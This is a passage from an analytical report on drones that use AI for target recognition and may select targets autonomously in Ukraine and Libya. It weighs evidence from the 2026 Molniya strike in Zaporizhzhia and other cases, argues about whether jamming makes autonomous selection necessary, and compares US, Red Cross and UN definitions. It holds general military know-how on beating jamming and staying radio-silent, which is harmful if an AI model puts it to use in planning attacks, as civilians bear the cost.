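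Crews have some protections that the participants lacked. At Borysivka a surveillance drone had found signs of the enemy beforehand, and the navigator compared the imagery with a map before he and the pilot settled on the building. The best safeguard is probably a second person who checks the target without first seeing the software's box, because the software's mistake can't influence that person's judgement. Crews may also see the result of a strike through another drone's camera and learn which kinds of box to distrust. This helps more when the software has mistaken a haystack for a target than when it has mistaken a civilian truck for a military one, because the two kinds of truck look much the same when they burn.

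Other features of the job make over-reliance more likely. A pilot who rejects the last target the software marks as the battery runs down may lose the drone for no result, whereas a radiologist loses nothing by rejecting a suggestion. The software also lets less experienced people fly. A Khartiia pilot told the Times that the Bumblebee at first needed a professional but can now "fly with a newbie", and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly wary of it, and those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much. After a day's training, a new pilot might know about as much as the second group.

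If operators rejected only a third of false alarms, like the participants who held out against the robot, then on the road with 10 military vehicles they would also attack about six civilian ones. A trained crew should do considerably better, but no public experiment appears to have measured by how much. An army could find out cheaply by slipping known false boxes into training flights and counting how many its pilots accept.

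## Attacks in which the software may have chosen the target

Software that can mark a truck on an operator's screen can also attack it without waiting for the operator to approve the target. Since 2021, officials, manufacturers and investigators have claimed that drones did something like this in Libya and in the war in Ukraine. The claims are hard to check because such an attack can succeed without anyone watching a screen.

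### What would prove it

Proving that software chose the target in a particular attack would require showing three things: that the drone had no working link through which an operator might have marked or approved the target, that its software could pick one object out of several and attack it without approval, and, from a record or observation of the attack, that the software did so. Software can also choose a target while a person watches over a working link, but an outsider would then find it very hard to rule out that the person chose it.

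If a drone that never had a link to its operator hit a moving truck, that would come close to proving that the software chose the target, even without wreckage. Without a link, nobody could have marked the truck on the drone's video, and nobody could have entered its position before launch because it was somewhere else then. If the truck had been parked in the same place since morning, the crew could have programmed its coordinates. Most of the claims concern stationary targets, such as fuel tanks and parked aircraft.

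A missing antenna does not prove that the software chose the target. The drone could be following a preset route to coordinates that its crew entered, as cruise missiles have done for decades, or a pilot could be steering it through a fibre-optic cable.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best documented case comes from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine less than 20 km from the front. On 3 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, the government adviser on defence technology, posted a picture of what he said was an autonomous version of the Molniya drone. In the post, relayed by DSnews (2026), he wrote that Russian forces had begun using it in Zaporizhzhia on a large scale and that drone detectors no longer gave protection. Many of these detectors pick up a drone's radio signals. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, also reported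 that the new drones might evade conventional early warning.

Three days later, a Molniya flying in a group of about six dived towards a petrol station in the city. It failed to get round a building next to the station, hit the wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run away, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

On 24 August The New York Times reported that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators had concluded that no person was steering the drone. According to Meduza's summary of the article, *NYT* (2026), they had examined wreckage from this strike and from other Molniyas that hit the city. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the six was transmitting radio signals.

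Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the device was its product. The company said it doesn't sell the module in Russia and can't trace resold units.

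The investigators could read one module because its data were not encrypted. It held images of terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course. It also held code that, according to the experts, showed what kinds of object the developers had trained the software to recognise and attack. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that these included propane tanks.

The investigators inferred from these findings that operators had sent the drone to this particular petrol station and that, once it arrived, the software had picked the exact target, probably the propane tanks. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, said that machines were now making the decision to strike.

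### What wreckage can and can't show

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering by ordinary radio, but a pilot might have used another connection. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Russian military blogger who credited earlier strikes on Zaporizhzhia in September 2025 to carrier drones that used Ukrainian SIM cards. A detector that covers only the usual drone frequencies could miss a mobile-phone modem. Russia also flies some Molniyas on fibre-optic cables long enough to reach the city from the front.

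A modem or fibre-optic link seems unlikely here. A modem also needs an antenna, though a small one, and a spool for 20 km of fibre is bulky enough for investigators to notice. Meduza, The Insider and Rzeczpospolita mention neither a modem nor a spool. If the drone had no link of any kind, target lock is also ruled out, which leaves a preset route or autonomous target selection.

The Nvidia module is a general-purpose computer, so its presence doesn't establish which happened. A drone might use it to match terrain, follow an object that an operator has marked, or choose an object itself. On 12 August Ukrainian military intelligence reported the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider. The terrain images explain how the drone found the petrol station without satellite navigation, but it would have needed to do that in both cases, so they don't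 settle the question either.

So the argument rests mainly on the code. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the newspaper that the system was a preprogrammed tool, trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. This supports the claim that the software could recognise a propane tank, but what the program does next matters more. It might attack at once, wait for an operator's approval, or only correct the drone's aim around coordinates that people had entered. A drone without a link can't wait for approval, and independent experts could tell which of the other two applies if they had the code.

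It is also unclear which drone the readable module came from. Meduza places it in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", but many Molniyas have struck the city. According to Rzeczpospolita, the two drones the reporters saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and the article showed no wreckage from the one that killed the three people. Crews can load new software between launches, so a module from another drone is better evidence of Molniyas' general capabilities than of what the drone in the fatal attack did.

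Investigators will often face this problem, because a drone that detonates destroys much of the evidence. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video feeds. Any record is then only on the drone itself, next to the explosive. The best-preserved modules come from drones that failed to detonate, so they are seldom from attacks that killed anyone.

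A log of the objects that the software detected during the final approach, with times and scores, would supply much of the missing proof, but Meduza, The Insider and Rzeczpospolita don't mention one. They also quote no Russian official and give only the Ukrainian explanation of the code.

The point of impact doesn't show whether the software chose the target. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* states as fact that the drone was targeting the propane tanks when it crashed into a wall, but a drone on a preset route could have hit the same wall if its coordinates were slightly wrong or if terrain matching put it a few metres off course.

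A series of attacks could provide better evidence than a single one. If petrol stations moved their tanks and the drones kept hitting them, preset coordinates would be unlikely to explain the hits, unless Russian forces had photographed the new positions. Rzeczpospolita reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have begun to disguise propane tanks from image recognition. A drop in hits on disguised tanks would suggest that the software was using image recognition to find them, because the disguise wouldn't affect a drone flying to fixed coordinates.

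### People chose the petrol station

Some of the coverage attributes more to the software than the investigators did. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes a system "operating entirely on its own", but also says that people sent the drone to the area near the station. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

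Whether a human was in the loop depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, people chose it and the software only looked for the best place to hit, much as target-lock software might move its aim from a truck's bonnet to its cab. If the target was a propane tank, the software chose it from the few tanks on the site. No investigator suggested that the software selected the three people. According to the investigators, it aimed at a tank and missed, and the explosion killed people nearby.

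The operators' decision to attack a petrol station had already put anyone there in danger, but they also gave up the chance to check the station again before impact. If they launched from 20 km away and the drone flew at 100 km/h, they would have lost all influence over the attack 12 minutes before impact, long enough for every customer to leave and others to arrive. A drone on a preset route has the same defect, whether or not its software selects a target at the end of the flight.

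The same software would have far more targets to choose from if a crew sent it to a district instead of a single site and included vehicles in its target profile. Local services told reporters that the Russian tests around Zaporizhzhia had involved military objects as well as petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks. The size of the area and the number of target types in the profile determine how much the operators leave to the software, and neither is visible from the outside of a drone.

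### How far to trust the finding

All the investigators were Ukrainian, and Ukraine benefits when the world sees Russian weapons as reckless, so it matters which findings outsiders checked. The reporters saw two drones and photographed a module inside each, and Nvidia recognised its product. Outsiders had to trust the Ukrainian side's reading of the code, on which most of the argument depends.

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of autonomous warfare in Ukraine, said that if the findings about 6 July hold up, this would be the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack by a drone with such a self-targeting system. Rzeczpospolita includes that condition, but The Insider omits it and writes that she called the attack the first documented instance. Bondar also called the Nvidia module the "best proof" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. That claim is broader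 and much easier to support than a claim about whether software or a person chose the target on a particular day.

In March 2025, Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that Ukrainian military contacts thought press accounts of AI warfare were greatly exaggerated, and that this had prompted her study. Her skepticism about such accounts makes her willingness to take the Zaporizhzhia findings seriously more telling, though her condition still applies.

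The software in these Molniyas could probably pick out a propane tank, and Russian forces probably meant it to do so on 6 July. There is no proof that it had picked one before the drone hit the wall.

### The V2U and the MS001

Ukrainian military intelligence described another Russian attack drone, the V2U, in June 2025. OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises the agency's report that Russia was using the drone in the Sumy region and that it searched for and selected targets autonomously. The V2U carries the same Nvidia module as the Molniyas and also navigates by matching terrain images. Rzeczpospolita lists it among the drones Russia has tested around Zaporizhzhia.

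A second entry, OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), states that the V2U works without any communication channel and has attacked groups of people, including at markets. If true, this would be more serious than the Zaporizhzhia strike, because the target profile would apparently include people. But the summary is AI-generated from press coverage, and it names no market and gives no date. An attack on a market also would not show by itself that the software recognised a crowd, because a market, like a petrol station, has a fixed location that a crew could have programmed the drone to fly to.

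According to International Business Times Australia, Ukrainian intelligence found an Intel wireless adapter among the V2U's parts, which also leaves some doubt about whether the drone lacks a channel to an operator. The adapter may only load data before launch, but someone would have to check that before ruling out an operator. The evidence for the V2U is therefore reasonable on what the drone was built to do, but weak on whether its software chose the target in any particular attack.

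The main source on the MS001, a version of the long-range Shahed drone, is a LinkedIn post by the Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes him as writing that it "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". Ukrainian air defences had intercepted one in the Sumy region, so he may have known its components well. But according to TechSpot, his post also says that the drone has real-time telemetry, which sends back data about its flight, so it must have a transmitter. The MS001 may still be unable to receive commands, but it lacks the radio silence that made the Molniyas suspicious.

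Others thought the same kind of hardware had a more limited purpose. Analysts cited by UNITED24 Media compared the vision system of a new AI-equipped Shahed to a missile's seeker head, which steers the weapon onto its target at the end of the flight. One military commentator wrote that the Nvidia module was for terminal targeting, "essentially functioning as a self-guiding warhead", and compared it with the one in the V2U. Beskrestnov similarly expected an operator to indicate the target to a homing Shahed over a video channel.

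These readings could describe the same attack. A long-range drone might fly to a power station on a preset route and then use its seeker to find the transformer. One observer could call that precise terminal guidance, and another could say that the drone identifies its target by itself, as with the propane tanks. Which description fits better depends on whether people specified the particular transformer or only the type of object.

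### Ukraine's tests in Crimea and near Chasiv Yar

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in an interview published by The New York Times on 31 July 2026 that Ukrainian forces had also tested systems that select targets independently, in occupied Crimea in recent months. The targets were fuel depots and military equipment. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports that in the same interview he argued for robots to do the fighting whenever possible.

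Fedorov's account is fairly strong evidence that the tests took place, because he had recently run the ministry and the admission was awkward for Ukraine. Ukraine officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, although testing one doesn't strictly contradict that position. Outsiders can check little of his account because the summaries don't identify a drone, strike or date. A fuel depot also raises the same doubt as the petrol station, since a crew can enter its coordinates. A strike on military equipment that had moved since the last reconnaissance would be a better test of whether the software chose the target.

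The reports also differ on casualties. According to Rzeczpospolita, Fedorov said that no civilians had died in the tests. Meduza writes that nobody has reported any deaths from them. Fedorov's statement doesn't cover soldiers, and some deaths may have gone unreported, so neither report shows that the tests killed no one.

A report on 10 June 2026 quoted Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, as saying that ten Ukrainian quadcopters equipped with AI had attacked Russian troops near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, around the middle of 2024. According to the Ukrainian technology site Dev.ua, the drones flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets by itself. He said they killed several Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck.

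If this is accurate, the software had far more freedom than in Zaporizhzhia. The crew specified an area and a time within which, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, "Everything it sees will be killed." Kokhanovskyy also said that the drones had no connection and sent no video. His description covers the first two parts of the proof, but he offered no record of what the software did during the attack.

Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and the description comes from someone in the drone business. It is also unclear from his account how he knew the result. If the drones sent back no video, a reconnaissance drone or soldiers on the ground must have counted the casualties, and footage from a reconnaissance drone would be the obvious evidence to publish. The CSIS study, which came out after the alleged test, still described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration. This is only slight evidence against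 the claim, because the study's interviewees might not have known or spoken about a secret trial with ten drones.

Small Wars Journal overlooks a United Nations report from five years earlier when it writes that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal weapons against people in combat.

### Libya, Saker Scout and Spiderweb

In March 2021 the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported that armed drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from the Tripoli area in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. The panel said such systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and many newspapers concluded that a drone had killed people without a human directing it.

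The panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 reached Libya, but it doesn't show who or what chose the targets there. The panel wrote that armed drones "or" autonomous weapons had engaged the retreating troops "remotely", which suggests operators at a distance. It identified no attack in which a Kargu-2 was working without a link, and no person killed in that way. The panel was tracing breaches of the arms embargo, and the weapon's presence in Libya was a breach whoever chose its targets. STM's chief executive later said that the drone couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, although the company had earlier advertised the drone's autonomous abilities.

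The Ukrainian company Saker made a more direct claim in October 2023, telling New Scientist that its Scout quadcopter had begun to attack without an operator on a small scale. The Scout can drop bombs and recognise 64 types of Russian military object. As with Kokhanovskyy's test, the claim came from people who knew the software and stood to gain from the publicity. They named no strike that an outsider could examine. The Scout's ability to recognise 64 types of object also does not show how often it attacked one without approval.

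Operation Spiderweb is included here mainly because of how people have described it. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones at Russian air bases from trucks parked nearby. President Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. According to the security service, drones that continued under AI after losing their signal followed a planned route, and their charges detonated automatically when they reached a designated target. By that account, people had designated the targets beforehand, so the operation is better evidence of software completing an attack than of software choosing a target. The security service did not describe any drone picking another bomber after finding its assigned one gone, which would have been a case of software choosing the target.

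### The cases compared

The last column is only about whether the software chose the target in an attack. There can be convincing evidence that a weapon's software is able to choose targets but almost none that it has done so.

| Case | What the software could reportedly do | Reported use | Evidence that it chose a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Find propane tanks at a site that people had chosen | Killed three civilians after hitting a wall | Moderate: no antennas and readable code, but only Ukrainian experts interpreted the code, and the module may come from another drone |
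| V2U, 2025–26 | Search for and select targets without a link | Sumy and Zaporizhzhia regions, with alleged attacks on markets | Weak: intelligence on the components, but no documented strike |
| MS001, 2025 | Identify and attack targets without commands | At least one intercepted in the Sumy region | Weak: one general's post, telemetry on board, and a rival explanation as terminal guidance |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | Select targets independently | Fuel depots and military equipment | Moderate that tests took place, weak for any single strike |
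| Quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Search an area and attack whatever they found | Several soldiers allegedly killed and a truck destroyed | Weak: a developer's claim, which Kyiv has not confirmed |
| Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | Continue to a designated target after losing the signal | Parked aircraft at Russian air bases | Very weak: people had designated the targets |
| Saker Scout, 2023 | Recognise 64 types of military object and attack them | Small-scale use, according to the maker | Weak: the maker's claim, without a named strike |
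| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Attack without a data connection | Retreating soldiers, possibly by other drones | Very weak: no identified autonomous attack, and a denial by the maker |

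## Does jamming make autonomous target selection necessary?

*Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, calls the autonomous weapon "not a choice but a military necessity". It argues that jamming breaks radio links and fibre-optic cable is a dead end, so a machine that has lost its operator must be able to decide alone. Roman Yanenko reaches a similar conclusion in *"Скайнет" по-українськи* (2026), a blog post on the Ukrainian site Obozrevatel. He expects people to hand lethal decisions to software because they can no longer trust the link, not because they trust machines.

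Both versions leave out steps. In full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The link will often fail.
2. It will fail before the operator can mark a target.
3. No other means will keep the operator connected.
4. Software can choose targets well enough.
5. A side that abstains from autonomous target selection will lose to one that doesn't.

If any of these is false, autonomous target selection might still be useful to an army, but jamming wouldn't make it necessary.

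### Most lost links call for target lock

Hardly anyone disputes that drones' radio links often fail. Qubit reports that Ukrainian FPV pilots hit their targets 40 to 60 per cent of the time in favourable conditions in 2023, and less than 20 to 30 per cent of the time in heavily jammed sectors by mid-2024. This probably overstates the decline, because it compares good conditions with the worst sectors.

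Links also fail without jamming. Yanenko writes that on 14 October 2026, Ukrainian terminals for Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing connection at speeds above about 160 km/h. Crews of jet-powered interceptors reported failed missions and lost drones. Ten days later, the Defence Ministry reported stable connections at over 400 km/h. A foreign supplier can therefore cut the link as effectively as an enemy can, though in this case restoring the service fixed the problem.

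A lost link is a reason to let software finish an attack, but it is a reason to let software choose the target only if the pilot hasn't already chosen one. In Qubit's own example, operators' video turned to static a few hundred metres from the target, and the drone then crashed or wandered until its battery died. A pilot that close has usually seen the target, so target lock would have been enough to finish the attack.

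The Slovak volunteer Jajcay recorded that enemy jamming brought down the drone on 31 per cent of his crew's sorties. Suppose that, out of 100 drones, 21 lose the link when the pilot could already have marked a target and 10 lose it before that. Target lock could save up to 21 attacks, and autonomous selection could save at most 10 more. The argument that jamming makes autonomous selection necessary depends heavily on this split, which no public record appears to contain.

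### Links that fail too early

CSIS describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable equipment protects valuable assets with a bubble 200 to 300 m in radius, while larger installations disrupt links over much wider areas. When recognition software worked only at 300 m, a drone reached the edge of the bubble before the software could help. CSIS now puts the software's range at an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. If the pilot locks on at 1 km, a drone flying at 25 m/s takes about 28 seconds to reach a 300 m bubble.

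Alexei Zhuravlyov, deputy head of the defence committee in Russia's lower house of parliament, claims that the newest drones lock on from 3 km away, and that only an enormous jammer could stop them at that distance (PolitNavigator's *«РЭБы становятся бесполезными»*). He may be exaggerating the range, but he is right that jamming at that distance takes a very powerful jammer. In the earlier example, where the pilot is 5.5 km from the truck, a jammer on the truck needs about 5 times the power of the pilot's radio to cut the link when the drone is 1 km away, and about 144 times when it is 3 km away.

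Wide-area jamming is a better case for autonomous selection, because it can cut the link several kilometres before the drone reaches any target. But the link may return once the drone has crossed the jammed zone. The VGI-9, which manufacturers told CSIS is one of the most widely used guidance systems, has a cruise mode like the TFL-1's, which lets the pilot search for a target on the far side. Software has to select the target only if the link fails before the pilot has chosen one and does not come back.

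### A truck, a power station and a convoy

If the truck is already on the operator's screen, the operator can mark it and the software can follow it.

Jamming doesn't make autonomous target selection necessary for strikes on buildings such as power stations. Buildings don't move, so people can choose one before launch and a drone can reach it by navigation alone. According to CSIS, Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a 60 km wide strip of jammers along the border. They follow routes of more than 1,000 points by matching the terrain to stored images. Russia's Geran drones, its version of the Shahed, also navigate by matching images, as Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, government adviser Serhii Beskrestnov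 says two jamming zones over Kyiv block Shaheds guided by satellite or radio, but autonomous ones still strike the city.

Autonomous target selection is hardest to avoid when the target is a convoy moving 95 km behind the front, where no link reaches. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs 57 minutes to get there, and in that time trucks driving at 36 km/h cover 34 km. By then the coordinates from the last reconnaissance flight are useless, and no operator has an image to mark a target on, so the attack can only happen if the software selects a truck.

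One expert told UNN that AI selects and recognises targets in practically every video of Ukrainian drones striking Russian supplies at long range. Dmytro Zhluktenko said, as relayed by UNIAN, that a human largely remains in the loop. Both statements can be true if the software proposes trucks and an operator approves them over a satellite link. Hornet crews have such a link through Starlink, so an operator may be able to approve a strike even on a convoy 95 km away.

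### Whether any other link would hold

Alexei Anpilogov, a Russian military commentator, says in Ukraina.ru's *Война без людей* (2026) that electronic warfare can affect any radio link. He says only a cable avoids this, but its range is limited and it reveals the position of both the drone and its operator. Qubit adds that fibre never spread widely in Ukraine, which seems inconsistent with the hundreds of thousands of fibre-optic drones the army has received. Anpilogov's point about range is stronger, because no cable in use comes close to reaching a convoy 95 km away.

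An enemy may be able to jam any single link without being able to jam every link everywhere. In 2024 the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft with a frequency-hopping, high-powered link, against seven powerful jammers at a Ukrainian range. CSIS reports that it passed. Ukrainian forces then launched a V-BAT from 40 km behind the front and flew it another 95 km into contested territory, where it found a battery of Buk air-defence missiles and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike.

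The V-BAT shows that a link can survive at that distance, but at the time Shield AI could build only 120 a year. Its link doesn't show what a cheap attack drone can carry, although a single V-BAT can find targets for many other weapons.

CSIS's other example is the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone that reportedly makes its final approach largely under manual control, even to targets more than 1,250 km away. But one operator said these missions often run without a video channel, and officials wouldn't explain how the drone stays in contact, so it is hard to tell what the operator can see or change.

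The case for autonomous target selection is therefore strongest for an army that lacks dependable satellite service or expects to lose it.

### Software would have to choose where choosing is hardest

Another expert comment in UNN's article describes a drone that stores a database of tanks, armoured vehicles and transport and can carry out its task on its own. CSIS writes that AI can detect and classify targets faster and more accurately than human operators. Neither supports its claim with a test in which software chose among military and civilian vehicles on a real road.

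Developers and analysts are often more cautious. Iryna Terekh runs Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of long-range drones that has an interest in selling capable software, but she told UNN that a human should still make the final decision. CSIS concludes that full autonomy remains high-risk unless operators can understand how the software reaches its decisions.

The claim that no link will hold is also in tension with the claim that software can choose targets well. Software makes the fewest false proposals close to the front, but drones there can use fibre-optic links, and pilots can often mark a target before jamming cuts the connection. Further back, where it is harder to keep an operator connected, civilian traffic makes more of the proposals wrong. In the earlier example of a road with 10 military vehicles among 200, a drone without a link would attack a civilian vehicle about half the time,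 because no operator could reject the false alarms.

Commanders could improve these odds by narrowing the target profile, for instance to columns of tanker trucks on a road closed to civilians. They would need good intelligence about the road before launch. The drone would also find fewer targets that fit the profile, so using autonomous selection more safely would gain the army fewer additional attacks.

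### What a side loses by abstaining

LB.ua headlined its interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, "It is already impossible to stop development." Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, told RBC-Ukraine that whoever masters the technology first will gain a substantial advantage, and compared the situation to the creation of the nuclear bomb. He expects people to set only the parameters for large numbers of drones and ground robots, which will then act autonomously.

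Some evidence suggests that Russia won't abstain from autonomous target selection. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can already find, select and strike targets without an operator. American and Russian diplomats also had a provision on human control removed from a United Nations draft in late September, according to a Washington Post report relayed by RBC-Ukraine.

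Some of the people with the most to lose from falling behind still want to slow down. President Zelensky told the UN General Assembly that month that AI might begin deciding what happens on the battlefield as early as the following year, and that "we need to slow the process" before then (Vanguardia's *La guerra en Ucrania debe terminar*). Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, called autonomous drones a "plague of the third millennium", according to 24 Kanal. Neither man proposed that Ukraine stop alone. They worry that competition will drive both armies to adopt weapons that leave everyone worse off. That worry is compatible with Firsov's prediction about what the armies will do.

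That prediction doesn't show that the side that abstains will lose. It would keep target lock, image-based navigation and recognition software with human approval, giving up only the attacks that need the software to choose. In the example of 100 flights, that is at most 10 hits, and fewer once wrong choices are subtracted. If its other drones hit half the time, the abstaining side could replace those hits by launching about 20 more. Extra drones wouldn't help against convoys that no operator can reach, and losing those attacks could be serious if the convoys carry most of an army's fuel. Anyone who thinks abstaining would decide the war needs to show how much of the enemy's supply moves where no link can reach.

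### Reasons that would remain without jamming

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is a separate reason to automate. Ukrainian officials and manufacturers repeatedly told CSIS that their central aim is to replace soldiers in direct combat with machines. CSIS calls this an "existential necessity" because Russia has a larger army and Ukraine is short of people, training capacity and time. Machines also don't get tired or stressed. Ukraine has no written strategy for this, but CSIS found that the shared aim already guides what commanders buy.

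Soldiers can stay off the battlefield and still decide whether to attack, as the remote-controlled attack at Lyptsi showed. Even in the long-term vision that officials described to CSIS, a human makes that decision.

Besides jamming, Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics gives another reason for autonomy, which is that it lets one operator control more drones (24 Kanal). But most of a pilot's time goes into flying and searching. Suppose a manual attack takes ten minutes and a proper look at the target takes 30 seconds. If software does the flying and searching, one operator could in theory approve 20 attacks in that time. In practice requests would bunch up, and if five drones found targets at once, the last would wait two minutes for review. Even so, a shortage of operators is a much better reason to automate flying and searching than to automate approval.

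Speed is a stronger reason for autonomous target selection in some attacks than in others. Dmytro Sofyna, who heads the research centre Winstars.AI, told RBC-Ukraine that algorithms can make the time between detecting a target and acting several times shorter. Zelensky has warned that AI will speed up decisions beyond what humans can react to (Mediafax's *Zelenski avertizează că armele bazate pe inteligență artificială vor schimba războiul*). Seconds matter when a drone guards a trench against incoming FPV drones, a use The Fourth Law plans for. But on a 57-minute flight to a convoy, an operator who takes 20 seconds to approve an attack hardly delays it.

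Radio silence is the reason for autonomy that conflicts most directly with human approval. Transmitting video can reveal a drone, and Beskrestnov has said that AI can make Russian strike drones harder for Ukrainian electronic intelligence to notice, according to UNN. Even without jamming, a drone that must never transmit has to strike without approval unless it trails a cable, because an operator can't approve a target without seeing it.

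Jamming may not be the main cause of the shift. In *«Системи мають бути простими, зрозумілими та стійкими»*, the Ukrainian government newspaper *Uriadovyi Kurier* asked the weapons expert Bohdan Dolintse whether computing power or dense jamming was driving it. He named software that can run AI on the device itself as the main element. He did call AI critical in the last part of a flight when jamming stops the operator from controlling the drone, but target lock already does that job.

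### Does target lock lead to autonomous selection?

Target lock and autonomous target selection can use the same camera and small computer. Kryzhanivska reports that Russian autonomous systems run on cheap, widely available parts such as the Raspberry Pi 4 hobbyist computer or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. CSIS writes that Ukrainian firms can update a function such as target recognition without redesigning the whole drone. An army with many thousands of target-lock modules might therefore be able to add target selection with new software, if the modules are powerful enough.

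The Fourth Law plans to add autonomous functions in stages. Its road map, as CSIS describes it, starts with terminal guidance, then adds automatic bomb release, automatic targeting, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing. The company hopes that, with the first three combined, a pilot will need only to launch the drone and set a point on the map. The drone would then attack and return in complete radio silence.

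This shows that target lock can make selection easier to build. Evidence that it leads armies to adopt selection would be units with target lock receiving selection earlier than similar units without it, preferably on the same modules. Another sign would be developers making an approval step optional after first requiring it. The interceptors that attack without approval when they lose their link come close to this, although they operate where there are few civilian objects.

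There is some historical evidence against the claim. The Harpy could attack radars by itself long before FPV drones had target lock. The Maverick and the Javelin have locked onto targets for decades and still depend on a person to choose them. The comparison is imperfect, because there was no cheap, good recognition software for most of that time.

Target lock also reduces the need for autonomous target selection. In the example of 100 flights, an army would lose 31 attacks to jamming without target lock and perhaps 10 with it, so autonomous selection could save fewer attacks. Commanders may decide that saving those few isn't worth using a weapon whose choices they can't check. Valle (2026) writes in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

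## Which of these drones count as autonomous weapons?

An army that decides against autonomous target selection has to know which of its drones this rules out. Manufacturers' descriptions are little help, because manufacturers use "autonomous" both for target lock and for drones that find targets by themselves. Definitions from the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a United Nations expert group are more useful. Most drones flying in Ukraine are classified the same way under all three. The hard cases are mainly drones that people send to a particular place to attack whatever fits a description.

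### The definitions

*United States.* Under Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" after activation and the operator doesn't have to intervene again. Weapons that an operator can watch and override also count. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) still cited the directive's January 2023 version in November 2026.

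The directive also has a semi-autonomous class for weapons intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This class includes fire-and-forget missiles. It also includes missiles that lock on after launch, if the crew's procedures make it likely that the sensor will find only the selected targets.

In a 2026 paper that Sari quotes, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". In 2021, it had explained more fully that a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile. The user doesn't choose, or even know, the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike.

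*United Nations.* The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Lundgren and Wood quote the group's working definition, which covers weapons "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly effect while no human operator intervenes. The June draft didn't mention loss of life. In November, states agreed to develop an instrument over two years but not to negotiate a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

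Under the UN text, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, already contained a version of this rule. But a weapon doesn't count if it attacks a specific target, or a specific group of targets, that people have determined. Hours before the report's adoption, the chair recorded what "specific group of targets" meant, according to a United Nations transcript. The phrase covers targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified, but not a class of objects from which the system picks.

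The main terms compare roughly as follows.

| Term | US directive | Red Cross | UN group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Settle on an individual target or a specific group | Settle on the particular object to strike | Settle on the object, even if people chose its class |
| Engage | Attack the target | Attack the target | Attack in a way that can kill |
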